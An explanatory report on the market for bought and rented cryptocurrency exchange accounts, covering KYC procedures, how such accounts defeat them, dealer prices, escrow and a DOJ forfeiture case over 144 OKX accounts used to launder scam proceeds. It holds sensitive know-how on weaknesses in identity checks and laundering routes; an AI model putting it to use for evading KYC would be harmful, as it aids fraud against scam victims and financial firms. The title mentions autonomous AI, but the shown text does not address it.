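# Bought and rented exchange accounts: how they get past identity checks, how they are detected, and whether an autonomous AI could use them

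## What does an exchange check, and what does a bought account get past?

A cryptocurrency exchange is a business where people buy, sell and store digital currencies such as bitcoin. Most trading happens on centralised exchanges, which are companies that hold their customers' funds and match their trades. Many countries legally require these companies to find out who their customers are. The financial industry calls these identity checks KYC, for "know your customer", and an account that has passed them is a verified account. The checks keep out some people who badly want accounts, including fraudsters, people under sanctions and traders whom an exchange has barred, and a market has developed for verified accounts in other people's names.

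An exchange account has a named owner, the person or company whose identity the exchange verified, and a controller, whoever operates the account. For an ordinary customer, the two are the same. The named owner of a bought account has handed it over for a single payment, while the named owner of a rented account is paid to remain available for later checks.

People who dislike the checks can use a decentralised exchange, which is trading software on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. Anyone with a cryptographic key can use one, and these exchanges collect no information about their users, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). They are the smaller part of the market, though. *Market structure of cryptoasset exchanges*, a Bank of Canada note by Skavysh, Sharples and colleagues (2024), puts their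 volume in ordinary buying and selling at less than 15% of the centralised exchanges' volume.

The duty to check customers is also far from universal. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, surveys governments every year about how they regulate exchanges and similar firms. FATF (2026) reports that 95 of 130 responding jurisdictions, excluding those that ban the business entirely, say they require these firms to hold a licence or register. Formal assessments, however, found a satisfactory licensing requirement in only 59 of 149 jurisdictions.

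### Signing up as a person

Binance, the largest exchange by trading volume when the Bank of Canada note appeared, describes its procedure in *How to Complete Identity Verification for a Personal Account?* (2019), last updated in December 2025. A new customer picks a country of residence, enters personal details and supplies an image of an identity document. The customer then takes a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera rather than a photo, a recording or a synthetic video. Binance usually reviews the documents within 48 hours, and the customer cannot deposit cryptocurrency or trade until it approves them.

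Binance began requiring a government document and a face check from new customers only in August 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Binance Tightens Customer Verification Requirements* (2021). Before that, a customer could reach a "Basic" level by providing only personal information.

The exchange also has to keep sanctioned people out, so it compares customers' names with government lists. According to *A rapidly evolving landscape*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, the US sanctions office told the industry in October 2021 that the same duties apply to cryptocurrency as to ordinary money. Name screening can miss a sanctioned person who uses an unlisted stranger's account, because the exchange checks the stranger's name.

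How much a customer may do depends on how much the exchange has verified. At Binance.US, an American exchange separate from Binance, basic verification requires a legal name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, and advanced verification brings higher limits. Kraken's *Verification explained* gives a limit of $100,000 a month in cash deposits and withdrawals for ordinary verified accounts. Customers who want to move more need a higher level of verification, and businesses need a separate kind of account. A verified account's usefulness to a buyer therefore depends on its verification level as well as the name on it.

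### Signing up as a company

A company can't take a face check, so the exchange has to check its documents and the people behind it. The May 2025 version of Binance's *How to Complete Entity Verification* (2018) starts with the registration number, legal form, nature of the business and shareholding structure. The applicant also declares where the company's money comes from and how much it expects to trade each month. The guide then covers the directors, anyone else with significant control, the traders whom the company authorises to use the account, and the beneficial owner, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls the company.

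Other exchanges ask for much the same. Binance.US wants an organisational chart with ownership percentages and asks whether the company has done business with countries under US sanctions. Bitfinex's *Corporate Account Document Requirement Checklist* includes the minutes of the meeting where the company decided to open the account.

This is more paperwork than an individual faces, but much of it relies on what the company declares about itself. In Binance's procedure, the directors and beneficial owners supply identity documents, while the main trader takes the liveness check. The exchange can confirm that the people on the form exist, but it is much harder to establish whether the form leaves somebody out. This makes it possible to use a nominee director, who is listed as director in the company register but acts on someone else's instructions.

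### After sign-up

KYC continues for as long as the account is open. FATF expects exchanges to monitor transactions for suspicious patterns and to screen the outside wallets that their customers deal with. Its Travel Rule also requires an exchange to pass on information about the sender and recipient when it sends a customer's funds to another exchange. Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered that part of the survey, 91 had put the rule into law, but 55 of those had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over it. Even when exchanges follow the rule, a transfer from a bought account carries the name of the registered owner, not the buyer.

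Exchanges also recheck customers after they open an account. Binance's *What is Face Verification and How to Complete It Successfully?* (2025) says customers may have to show their face live when they log in, trade or withdraw, so that Binance can compare it with the document on file. Binance's terms also forbid sharing an account, even within a family. Companies can expect new questions about their business too. Revolut, which is a payments firm rather than an exchange, describes standard checks every one to three years in *I need to provide business information for my active account*.

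There is some evidence that criminals take such checks seriously. *SoK* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on tracing funds between blockchains, describes the case of ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency swap service that originally operated without KYC. Addresses linked to phishing and hacking made their last swap there the day before identity checks became compulsory. This shows that their users left but not where they went, and they could have moved to accounts in other people's names.

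### Identity at one moment, control at every other

At sign-up, the exchange ties an account to a document and a face. The risk depends on who controls the account afterwards, and the account holder can give the password to someone else while the face on record stays the same. Repeated face checks reduce this weakness, but each one establishes only who was in front of the camera at that moment.

In *Firms marketing super-fast customer on-boarding are vulnerable to account-opening, mule attacks*, Uri Rivner, who runs the financial-crime software firm Refine Intelligence, told Wolcott that some quick sign-up tools are identity verification and not really KYC. They confirm who the customer is but not why the customer is moving money. Rivner has a product to sell, but the distinction holds regardless. The industry's own definitions also cover more than a face and a document. The glossary of Notabene,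 a compliance vendor, defines "beneficial owner" to include the person on whose behalf somebody conducts a transaction. By that definition, the person controlling a bought account is a beneficial owner, and the exchange ought to know about them.

### Five cases that look alike

Many kinds of misused account look the same from outside. FATF's report describes a fraud network that allegedly laundered about €460 million, partly through exchange accounts in different names, before Spanish police broke it up in June 2025. That description fits accounts that were bought, rented, opened for invented people or set up through companies. The differences matter because each arrangement defeats a different part of the check and leaves a different person able to take the account back.

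| Case | How it comes about | What fails | Who can reclaim the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked account | A thief takes over the login of a genuine customer | The login check | The named owner |
| Bought account | A real person passes KYC, then hands the account over for one payment | The assumption that the named owner still runs it | The named owner, at the buyer's expense |
| Rented account | A real person passes KYC and stays on call for the controller | The same assumption, and renewed face checks too | The named owner, at any time |
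| Fabricated identity | Someone opens the account for a person who does not exist | The check that the identity is real | Nobody with a genuine claim |
| Company behind a nominee | A real company applies and conceals who directs it | The disclosure of the beneficial owner | The people whom the exchange has on file for the company |

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, has useful terms for the third column. Its *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* divides identity checking into validation (does this identity exist, and are the documents genuine?), verification (does it belong to the person presenting it?) and authentication (is the person logging in now the same customer?). A fabricated identity, which often mixes real and false details, gets past validation, while a hacker with stolen credentials gets past authentication.

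FinCEN classifies straw men, people who lend their legitimate credentials to someone else, under verification. That category fits bought accounts poorly, because verification gave the right answer when the seller's document was genuine and the seller's face matched it. When the buyer then logs in with the right password, authentication appears to succeed too. Neither step has malfunctioned, but the person the exchange identified no longer has anything to do with the account.

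FinCEN found that in reports American financial firms filed in 2021, 69% of the identity-related cases involved impersonation, 18% involved stolen credentials and 13% involved getting around verification. The last figure doesn't measure the size of the market in bought and rented accounts, because the category is broader than that and the data cover banks as well as exchanges. Firms can also report only what they notice, and customers who have sold their accounts, unlike those who were hacked, have every reason to keep quiet.

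The named owner's advantage is clearest in account recovery. When customers lose their phones or forget their passwords, exchanges use the original identity to let them back in. Binance's *How to Record a Video for My Reset 2FA Request* explains that a customer who has lost the second login factor may have to appear on video with the document that verified the account. Binance.US also requires the original document. After the reset, Binance (2024) blocks withdrawals for 48 hours, which gives the genuine owner some time to react if a thief made the request.

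These rules help victims of hacks, but they put the buyer of an account at constant risk, since the seller can use them to regain access, lock the buyer out and take whatever is inside. The buyer has no honest way to make the purchase permanent. Binance lets customers replace an expired document or record a change of name, but not transfer an account or substitute another person's ID. Someone who rents an account can have the named owner complete repeat face checks, but depends on that owner for as long as the arrangement lasts.

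These categories overlap in places. An identity mule is a person whose real identity is used to open an account that someone else controls, and some mules never find out. If a criminal opens an account with a stranger's stolen passport, the identity is real, but the stranger has sold nothing and could in principle claim the account. If the person is invented, nobody can come forward to claim it, and the controller can recover the account only by deceiving the exchange again.

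When a company uses a nominee to hide its owner, the exchange deals with the directors and traders it has on record. The owner may have a private agreement with the nominee, but showing it to the exchange would mean admitting that the application was false.

### What outsiders can see

Although blockchains are public, some of this can stay hidden because a centralised exchange does most of its business off the blockchain. After KYC, as Skavysh and colleagues describe, the exchange assigns the customer a deposit address on each blockchain it supports. When coins arrive there, the exchange knows whose balance to credit. It then moves them into a "hot" wallet, a shared pool from which it pays withdrawals, and may move any surplus to a "cold" wallet, which is usually offline. All these transfers appear on the blockchain. In *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset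 Service Providers* (2026), a study of Austrian providers, 89% of the transactions analysed went to the main hot wallet, directly or through a deposit wallet.

Trades within an exchange are not recorded on the blockchain. If a customer swaps bitcoin for ether, the exchange changes two numbers in its private ledger and moves no coins. MaiCoin's *Can I find my trading data (buys/sells) on the blockchain?* says that customers cannot find their trades there. Payments between two customers of the same exchange usually work the same way, according to ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists. An outsider can therefore see coins enter and leave the exchange, but generally cannot match deposits to withdrawals. Withdrawals come from the shared pool, and Coinbase bundles those from its trading balances so that they are not associated with any one user's address. Zheng and colleagues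 write that a traced path therefore often ends at the exchange's deposit address.

ICIJ reporters ran into this limit when they traced hundreds of millions of dollars from Huione, a Cambodian financial group that US authorities accuse of money laundering, to customer accounts at the exchanges Binance and OKX. GIJN's *Reporter's Guide to Investigative Cryptocurrency* explains that the reporters could tell the receiving addresses belonged to the exchanges because nearly everything that arrived there moved on to the exchanges' known hot wallets. They could not see what the customers did with the money next. Binance told ICIJ that it investigates users who deal with Huione, and OKX said it had restricted relevant accounts.

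The sale of an account is even less visible than a trade because no coins need to move. The seller hands over a login, and the deposit address stays the same. To learn more, an investigator has to ask the exchange, which can supply the named owner's documents and the account's internal history. If the account was bought, the documents lead to the seller, and only the history, such as who logged in and from where, may lead to the buyer.

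## Where do verified accounts come from, and what do they cost?

The named owner of a bought account has often never dealt with the buyer. Instead, a dealer gathers identities, gets accounts verified and advertises them. The person whose face the exchange has on file may have earned a few dollars from the dealer, or may not know the account exists.

CoinDesk's *For $200, You Can Trade Crypto With a Fake ID* (2021), an investigation of the trade in exchange accounts, describes three sources of accounts. Some people register in their own names and hand the accounts over. Dealers also open accounts with stolen or invented details and resell accounts that hackers have taken from genuine customers. *Exposing the Underground Mule-as-a-Service Economy* (2026), by KELA, a firm that sells intelligence about criminal forums, sorts mules, the people whose identities criminals use, by how much they know: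 some take part knowingly, some think they have a real job, and some don't know that a criminal is using their identity.

### People who lend a face

Russian-language forums call a person who lends an identity a "drop". In posts that CoinDesk translated, a user looking for this work learned that it required only a face and paid 1,500 to 2,000 roubles ($20 to $28) per check, with several possible in a day. One advert offered 500 roubles (about $7) for passing an exchange's verification. Some dealers act as agencies, matching customers with drops. Andrew Gunn, an analyst at the security firm ZeroFox, told CoinDesk about a group that hired people through a freelance-work site for $5 to $10 a check, then sold thousands of verified accounts on a single platform.

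*Unveiling the KYC Actor Industry*, published in 2022 by the blockchain security firm CertiK, draws on an interview with a man who had been taking identity checks for other people for more than three years. He earned $20 to $30 a time and said that most people who do this live in developing countries. CertiK also looked at more than 20 underground markets and found fees as low as $8. The man deceives interviewers for a living, so his word alone is weak evidence, but he showed CertiK records of his payments, and the amounts agree with the forum adverts. CertiK focused mainly on a different job, in which workers pose as the team behind a fraudulent cryptocurrency project so that investors will trust it. Playing the chief executive could pay up to $500 a week.

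CoinDesk found dealers asking $150 or more for a verified account, so the person who passes the check gets only a small part of the price. Some of the rest presumably covers failed applications and accounts that an exchange closes before the dealer can sell them.

Renting out an account pays its named owner for longer than selling it. Brazilians call the bank accounts that launderers buy, rent or steal *contas laranja* ("orange accounts"), and KELA found nearly 250,000 Telegram messages from people interested in acquiring, selling or using them. According to KELA, owners who rent out their accounts typically get 10% to 20% of the money that passes through, or a flat R$200 to R$500 a week (roughly $40 to $100). A 10% commission exceeds the highest flat fee once more than R$5,000 moves in a week, so a controller moving large sums would prefer the flat fee. These figures are for bank accounts,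 and KELA gives none for exchange accounts. Brazil recently made it a crime to rent out an account for moving illicit funds.

Recruiters look for people who need money, and KELA lists students, migrants, gig workers and the unemployed among their targets. Even mules who knowingly take part may not know which crime the money came from.

### People who think they have a job

Recruiters can enlist thousands of people who suspect nothing. Oleg Korniev, a dual citizen of Ukraine and Russia whose case returned to court in October 2026, pleaded guilty to money laundering and other charges over a network that operated from 2007 to 2014. Reddick (2026), in *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty*, reports that the network used more than 15,000 unwitting mules in the United States, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Australia.

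The network built websites for companies that did not exist and advertised jobs on them. Applicants took an employment test, received a contract, reviewed the company's policies and then entered their bank details on its website. Their job was to receive money and forward it to what they believed were legitimate company accounts abroad. The money came from 750 hacked American bank accounts.

The network laundered at least $10 million this way, or only about $670 per recruit. Either many recruits never handled a payment, or most handled one or two small ones before their banks stopped them or they had doubts and quit.

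The U.S. Department of Justice alleged a similar scheme in its indictment of a man named Musienko, who it said advertised for "Financial Assistants" and promised them about 5% of each overseas transfer. The Brazilians who knowingly rent out their accounts get two to four times that share, perhaps because they know what they are risking. However, the two markets are too different to draw a firm conclusion from the comparison.

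In both cases, the recruits operated the bank accounts themselves and followed instructions, so the recruiters did not need to take over their logins. An exchange account in a stranger's name requires more, because someone has to pass KYC and then give up control. A fake job is a plausible way to collect identity documents, since real employers ask for them too, but neither case shows recruiters using a fake job to open exchange accounts. Some named owners, including workers held captive in scam compounds, have even less choice than a deceived job applicant.

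### Stolen and invented people

CoinDesk's reporter reviewed a sample of accounts from several dealers, at three exchanges and two payment services. The accounts came with the named owners' dates of birth and addresses, and with Social Security numbers for the Americans. All the owners appeared to be real residents of the United States or the European Union. CoinDesk found four people in public databases whose names, birth years and cities matched, but it could not reach any of the owners by phone, email or social media, so it mailed letters to warn them.

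None of the companies would say whether the accounts were genuine, though Binance.US said it believed one was fake. It did not answer when CoinDesk asked whether "fake" meant that the account did not exist or that someone had opened it fraudulently.

One dealer told CoinDesk that its staff produced 1,500 to 2,000 "synthetic" accounts a month. Nobody has checked that figure, and the dealer was promoting its own business. It dismissed its competitors as tiny outfits or as sellers of accounts from people who were short of money or had been tricked. Gregory (2025), who works for Resistant AI, a company that sells fraud detection, explains in *Money Muling 2.0* that mixing real details with invented ones is attractive because a stolen but real Social Security number still matches when a firm compares it with an official register.

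A made-up person also needs an identity document, and for a few years a website called OnlyFake sold pictures of fake IDs for $15. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) recounts how its operator, Yurii Nazarenko, started out altering passport scans by hand in his grandfather's apartment in Ukraine. One good forgery could take him a week. He made templates to speed up the work, then built a website that filled them in automatically, and later added generative AI. Customers could choose an image that looked like a scan or one that looked like a photograph of a document lying on a table.

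The U.S. Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, says that customers used the site to generate at least 10,000 fake documents between about 2021 and 2024. Nazarenko, the site's creator, agreed to forfeit the proceeds, $1.2 million. At $15 each, that would be 80,000 documents, or more with the site's bulk discounts. The site therefore probably produced well over 10,000, unless customers were also paying for something else.

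Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a Manhattan judge considered the year he had already spent in jail sufficient punishment. By November 2026, after a period in immigration detention, he was free and living in Asia. OnlyFake no longer operates, but it inspired imitators, and the FBI has shut down some of its competitors.

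OnlyFake sold images of fake identity documents, not finished accounts. The images helped customers at banks and exchanges that accept a picture of a document, but a liveness check also requires a face, so the customer has to find someone to sit for it or fake a video. Gregory believes that many sellers of forged documents have moved into selling finished accounts, which sell for much more. His evidence is a map of links between the two kinds of website, which shows that the sites are connected but doesn't show that the same people run them. KELA cites an estimate that 2% of the fake documents detected in the past year came from generative AI tools, which leaves out any AI forgeries that went undetected.

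### What sellers ask

Nobody publishes reliable sale prices for verified accounts. The available figures are mostly asking prices, taken from adverts and private chats with dealers.

Several of these prices come from Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web*, which reports the 2023 Dark Web Price Index from the online security firm Privacy Affairs. Gregory's figures come from a month of research in 2025, in which Resistant AI's staff looked at more than a hundred websites and dozens of Telegram channels. The most recent price is from Resistant AI's *How to catch a farmed account* (August 2026), published after the company had spent a year buying accounts and tracking sellers. It gives an average of around $300 per account, which is a rough assumption and not a measured result.

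| Source | What the money buys | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinDesk, 2021 | An exchange or payment account | $150 to $500; $170 to $250 for the accounts reviewed | Asking prices |
| ZeroFox's analyst, in the same article | An exchange or payment account | $50 to $300 | Analyst's estimate |
| Protos, 2023 | An account at a named exchange | Paxful $20, Crypto.com $300, Binance $410, Kraken $1,170 | Index of advertised prices |
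| Gregory, 2025 | Mostly a bank or payment account | $344 on average; under $5 to over $2,000 | Asking prices |
| Resistant AI, 2026 | Mostly a payment-platform account | About $300 | Company's rough average |
| CertiK, 2022 | A person to pass one check | From $8, typically $20 to $30 | Market survey and one worker's earnings |
| KELA, 2026 | Rent of a Brazilian bank account | 10% to 20% of the money, or R$200 to R$500 a week | Typical payments to owners |

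Most prices for complete accounts are in the low hundreds of dollars. That order of magnitude is probably right, since the prices come from different researchers looking at different sellers. The figures can't be used to tell whether prices are rising or falling, because those from 2021 and 2023 are mainly for exchange accounts and the later ones are mainly for accounts at banks and payment firms.

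Even the one comparison between consecutive years is hard to interpret. In the 2022 edition of the Privacy Affairs index, a Kraken account cost $260 and a Binance account $250. A year later, the Kraken price had more than quadrupled, while the Binance price had risen by about two thirds. Kraken might have tightened its checks, or a cheap supplier might have left the market, but a single price per exchange isn't enough to tell.

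A typical account may well cost less than Gregory's $344 average, because some of the adverts ask for more than $2,000. A few very expensive listings had this effect in the neighbouring market for social media accounts. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces. The median asking price was $157, but the prices added up to more than $64 million, or an average of nearly $1,700 per listing.

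### What makes one account dearer than another

CertiK found that a sitter's fee rises sharply when the buyer needs a resident national of a country with a low perceived risk of money laundering. Financial firms let such a person use more services and are less likely to flag or reject them. The cheapest sitters pass basic checks for accounts in developing countries.

Accounts that have passed a more demanding check also cost more. The $20 Paxful account in the 2023 index had only the first level of verification, so the gap between its price and that of a $1,170 Kraken account is weak evidence of how strict the two exchanges were. Gregory argues that strong controls, or slow manual ones, make a firm's accounts scarcer and therefore more expensive. An exchange could in principle use the price of its own accounts as a rough measure of its KYC, but the measure would be poor because the price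 also depends on demand.

Gregory adds that company accounts cost more than personal ones because the application requires more paperwork, and that buyers pay extra for an account with some financial history. He suspects that the highest prices come from sellers who make accounts one at a time, without a repeatable process. If so, the most expensive seller is not necessarily the most capable.

The price of an account may not include bringing the named owner back for another check. One of Resistant AI's sellers promised that the buyer would have complete control and the real person would have no access, but that this person would appear for a liveness check for a further payment. Resistant AI did not publish the size of that payment, which may matter more than the original price to a buyer who expects to keep an account for months.

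### Trade between people who don't trust each other

If a seller takes the money and sends nothing, or a buyer takes the account and refuses to pay, the other side can't sue. Deals therefore usually go through escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until both sides have done what they promised. CertiK found that escrow was normal practice in the markets it studied, and Gregory reports that some Telegram channels run their own escrow services.

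Some marketplaces are built around this arrangement. IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026), an account of research by the security firm Recorded Future, describes Chinese-language platforms that each host hundreds or thousands of criminal sellers and hold the money while a deal goes through. The seller in the title dealt in phishing, stolen cards and money laundering, and had bought and sold at least 100 usernames. Sellers who can change names so easily can also escape a bad reputation, so having a neutral party hold the money is more useful than good reviews. The platforms require each seller to use only one of them at a time, and this seller complied, closing its shop on one platform before opening on another.

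FinTech Global reported in November 2025 that Resistant AI's researchers had tested whether they could buy a verified account ready for use. The seller first suggested escrow, then agreed to take half the money up front and half on delivery. After the first payment, he stalled. Resistant AI's 2026 article, which appears to describe the same purchase, says that he asked the researchers to trust him, sent what he said was a picture of himself on a moped and told them to wait until he got home. He eventually handed over a working account.

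The company papers that came with the account, however, were forged, and the company was missing from the business register of the US state where it supposedly existed. The identity document had the account holder's details but showed a different person from the selfie on file. The researchers wondered whether the seller had kept the good documents for himself. A buyer with these documents would have had trouble the first time the platform asked about the account.

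FinTech Global notes that the purchase proves at least some offers are real, although some people in the industry had thought account-selling was mostly a scam. But the account was at a payment platform, not an exchange, and one successful purchase doesn't show how often purchases fail. The same seller repeatedly promised the researchers more accounts but usually couldn't find them.

Resistant AI had a much smoother experience with a larger operation, which used escrow, sent a written description of the goods in advance and had separate staff for sales and technical support. Its documents belonged to a real person and registered business. Resistant AI says it was satisfied as a customer and considers this kind of seller the hardest to detect.

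Some sellers also promise to replace an account if the buyer loses access or the platform freezes it, according to adverts KELA found. This makes sense when accounts are cheap and short-lived, and Gunn described buyers who treat them as disposable, replacing each one as they lose it. But buyers have to trust the seller to keep the promise, and KELA also found forum users complaining about money launderers who had disappeared with their clients' funds.

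Escrow and replacement guarantees do little to protect a buyer from the named owner. Escrow protects the purchase price during the handover, but the owner can reclaim the account for as long as it exists. If a buyer keeps $50,000 in an account that cost $300, a replacement guarantee covers only the $300. The owner is more tempted to take the account back as the balance grows, so a buyer who understands this will move money through quickly or pay the owner not to reclaim it.

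Hacked accounts carry the same danger, even though the owner hasn't acted in bad faith. CoinDesk notes that the real customer may notice something strange and report it. Kraken told CoinDesk that it looks for stolen and mule accounts on sale and, depending on the case, returns them to their rightful owners or disables them. One Argentine seller in KELA's report advertises accounts as "unrecoverable", which suggests that buyers worry about losing them.

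### How big is the market?

ZeroFox told CoinDesk that it had found more than a million posts that advertised accounts in 12 months. CertiK counted over 500,000 members in the markets it studied. According to FinTech Global, Resistant AI found more than 150,000 offers in one month across 55 Telegram channels, covering over 3,000 companies.

None of these figures measures sales. The markets CertiK studied also handled ordinary swaps between cryptocurrency and cash, so many members may never have wanted an account in someone else's name. The groups ranged from 4,000 to 300,000 members, so the largest could account for more than half the total. People who joined several groups might also be counted more than once.

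Resistant AI's 150,000 offers came from channels with about 9,000 active users, or about 17 offers per user, and Gregory says that bots posted many of the messages. Dealers can advertise the same account every day until it sells, and can advertise accounts that don't exist yet. Gregory also found that 90% of the messages came from sellers. He says few buyers are visible because deals take place in private chats, which fits the company's own purchases. But the channels would look much the same if there were many sellers and few buyers.

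The firms that produce these numbers stand to gain from large ones. Resistant AI sells fraud detection, CertiK sells background checks, KELA sells criminal intelligence, and ZeroFox was working for Wirex, one of the payment companies whose accounts were on sale. The websites selling accounts are no more reliable, since their adverts show only what the sellers claim to have. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a survey of sites offering aged or already verified accounts, describes them as "alleging" to sell these accounts.

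CertiK's *KYC'd Wallet Sales on Dark Net Markets*, from 2023, started with just over 300 links to markets on the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software to visit. Only 80 links worked, and 12 of those markets carried adverts for verified accounts or related services. That is 4% of the original list, but the more meaningful figure is 15% of the markets CertiK could open. On the three busiest markets, about half the adverts had broken links and appeared to be reposts, and six seller names seemed to belong to only four sellers. Only one seller had a substantial record, with more than 100 sales of all kinds and 37 reviews.

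CertiK concluded that the dark-web trade was small and probably irrelevant to the overall level of cryptocurrency fraud, and that most of the activity was on Telegram and Discord. The survey also shows that a count of adverts can fall sharply when someone checks who posted them. Nobody has published a similar check of the much larger Telegram counts.

The closest available evidence of sales volume is the order numbers from the larger operation that Resistant AI bought from. Over several months, the numbers on the researchers' purchases rose from the 4000s to the 9000s. If they are genuine, the seller took about 5,000 orders in that time, worth about $1.5 million at $300 each. Resistant AI acknowledges that the numbers could be invented, and a seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate its sales. Even if they are real, they don't show how many of the accounts were at cryptocurrency exchanges,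 because the business covered at least 50 platforms.

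## How do scam groups move money through other people's accounts?

Scammers who have persuaded someone to send them cryptocurrency still have to hide where it came from. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025), filed in Washington on 18 June, gives one of the most detailed public accounts of how they do this. It covers 144 accounts at OKX, an exchange based in the Seychelles. The named owners had all supplied Vietnamese identity documents, but nearly all the accounts had logins from the Philippines. The accounts received more than 263,000 deposits worth about $3 billion, and 98% of this activity fell between November 2022 and November 2023.

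In a civil forfeiture case, the government sues property instead of a person. The defendant here is about 225 million USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to the value of another asset, in this case the US dollar). The complaint doesn't name any perpetrators, as Fortune (2025) noted. An FBI agent swore to its contents, but no court has tested them, so this is the prosecutors' version of events. The prosecutors leave open whether the people running the accounts were the scammers or launderers working with them.

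### From the victim to the seized addresses

The victims had fallen for what prosecutors call cryptocurrency confidence scams, better known as "pig butchering". A scammer contacts a stranger, often pretending to have the wrong number, and builds a friendship or romance over weeks or months. The scammer then introduces the victim to an investment app that displays invented profits. A man in Virginia, whom the complaint calls D.M., got a text from someone named "Anne" in about May 2023 and invested $485,000. When he tried to withdraw his money, the scammers demanded taxes and then a late fee of $63,000. He paid the late fee but still got nothing back, losing $548,000 in total.

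Victims sent money to a deposit address that belonged to the scammers, thinking they were paying into a trading platform. The money then went through a long series of transfers.

| Stage | Number | Money recorded there |
|---|---|---|
| First addresses, which scammers gave to victims | 93 | Over $62 million received |
| Intermediary addresses | From 8 to nearly 100 on the way to a single OKX account | Victims reported paying in another $68 million or so |
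| OKX accounts | 22 that received traced money from victims, then many of the other 122 | About $3 billion in deposits across all 144 |
| More intermediary addresses | 35 | About $513 million passed on to the seized addresses |
| Seized addresses | 7 | About $225 million held |

The amounts in the table can't be added together because the same money appears at several stages and can pass through the same stage more than once.

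Investigators traced the money with a rule called "last in, first out". When an address holds coins from several senders, the rule treats each payment out as coming from the most recent payment in. This is an accounting convention, since one USDT is the same as any other. A different rule would assign different coins to each victim but leave the overall route much the same.

In one case, a victim's money was quickly mixed with other people's. A woman called G.B. in the complaint sent about 37,566 USDT to one of the first addresses. Within minutes, all of it moved to an address that collected payments. It then went through a series of other addresses, including some that sent money in circles, and part of it ended up in a withdrawal of about 1.3 million USDT. The recipient split its funds into three nearly equal parts of about 500,000 USDT. Two of these moved on within an hour, and each then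 entered a separate OKX account in 21 transfers. The two accounts sent the money out again in 42 transfers to seven addresses. One of those addresses later paid about 4.5 million USDT into a seized address. Investigators attribute 4,466 USDT of that payment to G.B., about 12% of what she sent.

Other victims' money was even harder to follow. The former chief executive of a small Kansas bank is serving more than 24 years in prison for embezzling $47.1 million from it. In June 2023, the executive sent about 3.1 million USDT of the stolen money to one of the 93 addresses. Investigators connected that payment, through 17 transfers, to deposits totaling less than $198,000 at one OKX account nearly seven weeks later.

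### Why send the money through an exchange?

The controllers used these accounts to pass money through rather than to trade. In March 2023, one account received about 361,000 USDT over two days and sent all of it on to a single address, each time within minutes. Anyone can send USDT directly between addresses without an exchange, so routing it through the account added fees and had no obvious business purpose.

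Moving the money through OKX accounts left a gap in the public record, since outsiders generally can't match an exchange's deposits to its withdrawals. Prosecutors say the accounts turned OKX into a mixer, a service that combines many people's coins to hide their origins. Investigators needed OKX's internal records to link the deposits to the withdrawals.

Because the money passed straight through these accounts, a named owner who reclaimed one would often have found little to take, even if millions of dollars had passed through it that month.

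### What tied the accounts together

The 144 accounts were registered to separate customers, but 132 of them had logins from an internet address also used for at least two other accounts in the group. One internet address was linked to five accounts. The email addresses consisted of seemingly random letters followed by the customer's phone number. The accounts also sent money to and received money from the same outside addresses.

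People usually take their own KYC photographs, but someone else appeared to have taken the ones OKX collected for these accounts. The same objects and artwork recurred in the background, and one pair of pictures showed two account owners sitting next to each other in front of the same painting. One person appeared as the owner of at least two accounts, with the same identity card but a different photo for each.

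Investigators found a further link in the fees. Moving USDT on the Ethereum blockchain costs a small amount of another cryptocurrency, ether, so an address that holds only USDT can't send it until someone supplies the ether. Five of the seven seized addresses used ether that investigators traced to a handful of OKX accounts, which were either in the group or closely resembled the accounts in it. Those five addresses held more than 85% of the seized money.

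Any one of these links could have an innocent explanation. Colleagues share an internet connection, for instance, and a family might open several accounts in the same living room. Together, the links are strong evidence that one organisation ran the accounts. A later section covers how exchanges look for such patterns.

The evidence that nearly all of the $3 billion came from scams is weaker. Investigators identified 434 suspected victims and reached about 60, all but one of whom said they had been scammed. The complaint lists about $19 million in identified losses, but attributes them in one place to the 60 people interviewed and in another to all 434. Either way, that is less than 1% of the deposits. The $62 million that reached the first addresses and the further $68 million in victims' reports together equal only about 4%.

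Prosecutors argue that money not matched to a victim's report also came from scams, because full-time scammers have no large legitimate income and launderers avoid mixing clean money with dirty money except to disguise it. This is plausible, since many victims never file a report, but some of the money could have come from another business, legal or illegal.

### Who were the people in the photographs?

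In at least two of the KYC pictures, the account owner was holding or wearing a lanyard from a call centre in Manila. The company had advertised for Mandarin-speaking customer service staff and offered to pay travel costs for recruits from abroad. Prosecutors consider this consistent with a scam compound, a site where workers, many of them trafficked, run scams in shifts. They suggest that foreign workers there would explain why the documents were Vietnamese but the logins came from the Philippines.

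Forced labour in scam compounds is well documented. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged the alleged bosses of a compound in Burma where it said trafficked workers were beaten and forced to steal from Americans. A compound that holds its workers' passports, or can demand them, could also force the workers to open accounts.

Captive workers would suit a controller better than most identity mules. They are on site if the exchange asks for another face check, and they would find it hard to lock their captors out of the account and take the money. The controller also would not have to pay them rent for the account.

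However, there is no direct evidence that this happened to the 144 named owners. The complaint reports no interviews with them and states only that investigators believe they had nothing to do with the real ownership of the money. They could have been captives, ordinary employees who posed for a photo when a manager asked, or people who took a small payment. The job advert is also an imperfect match, because it sought Mandarin speakers and the documents were Vietnamese. The two lanyards are weak evidence about the other 142 accounts.

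### What were the accounts worth?

The complaint doesn't say anyone bought these accounts, and the photographs suggest the group produced at least some of them itself. The prices in the previous section still give an idea of what similar accounts would have cost.

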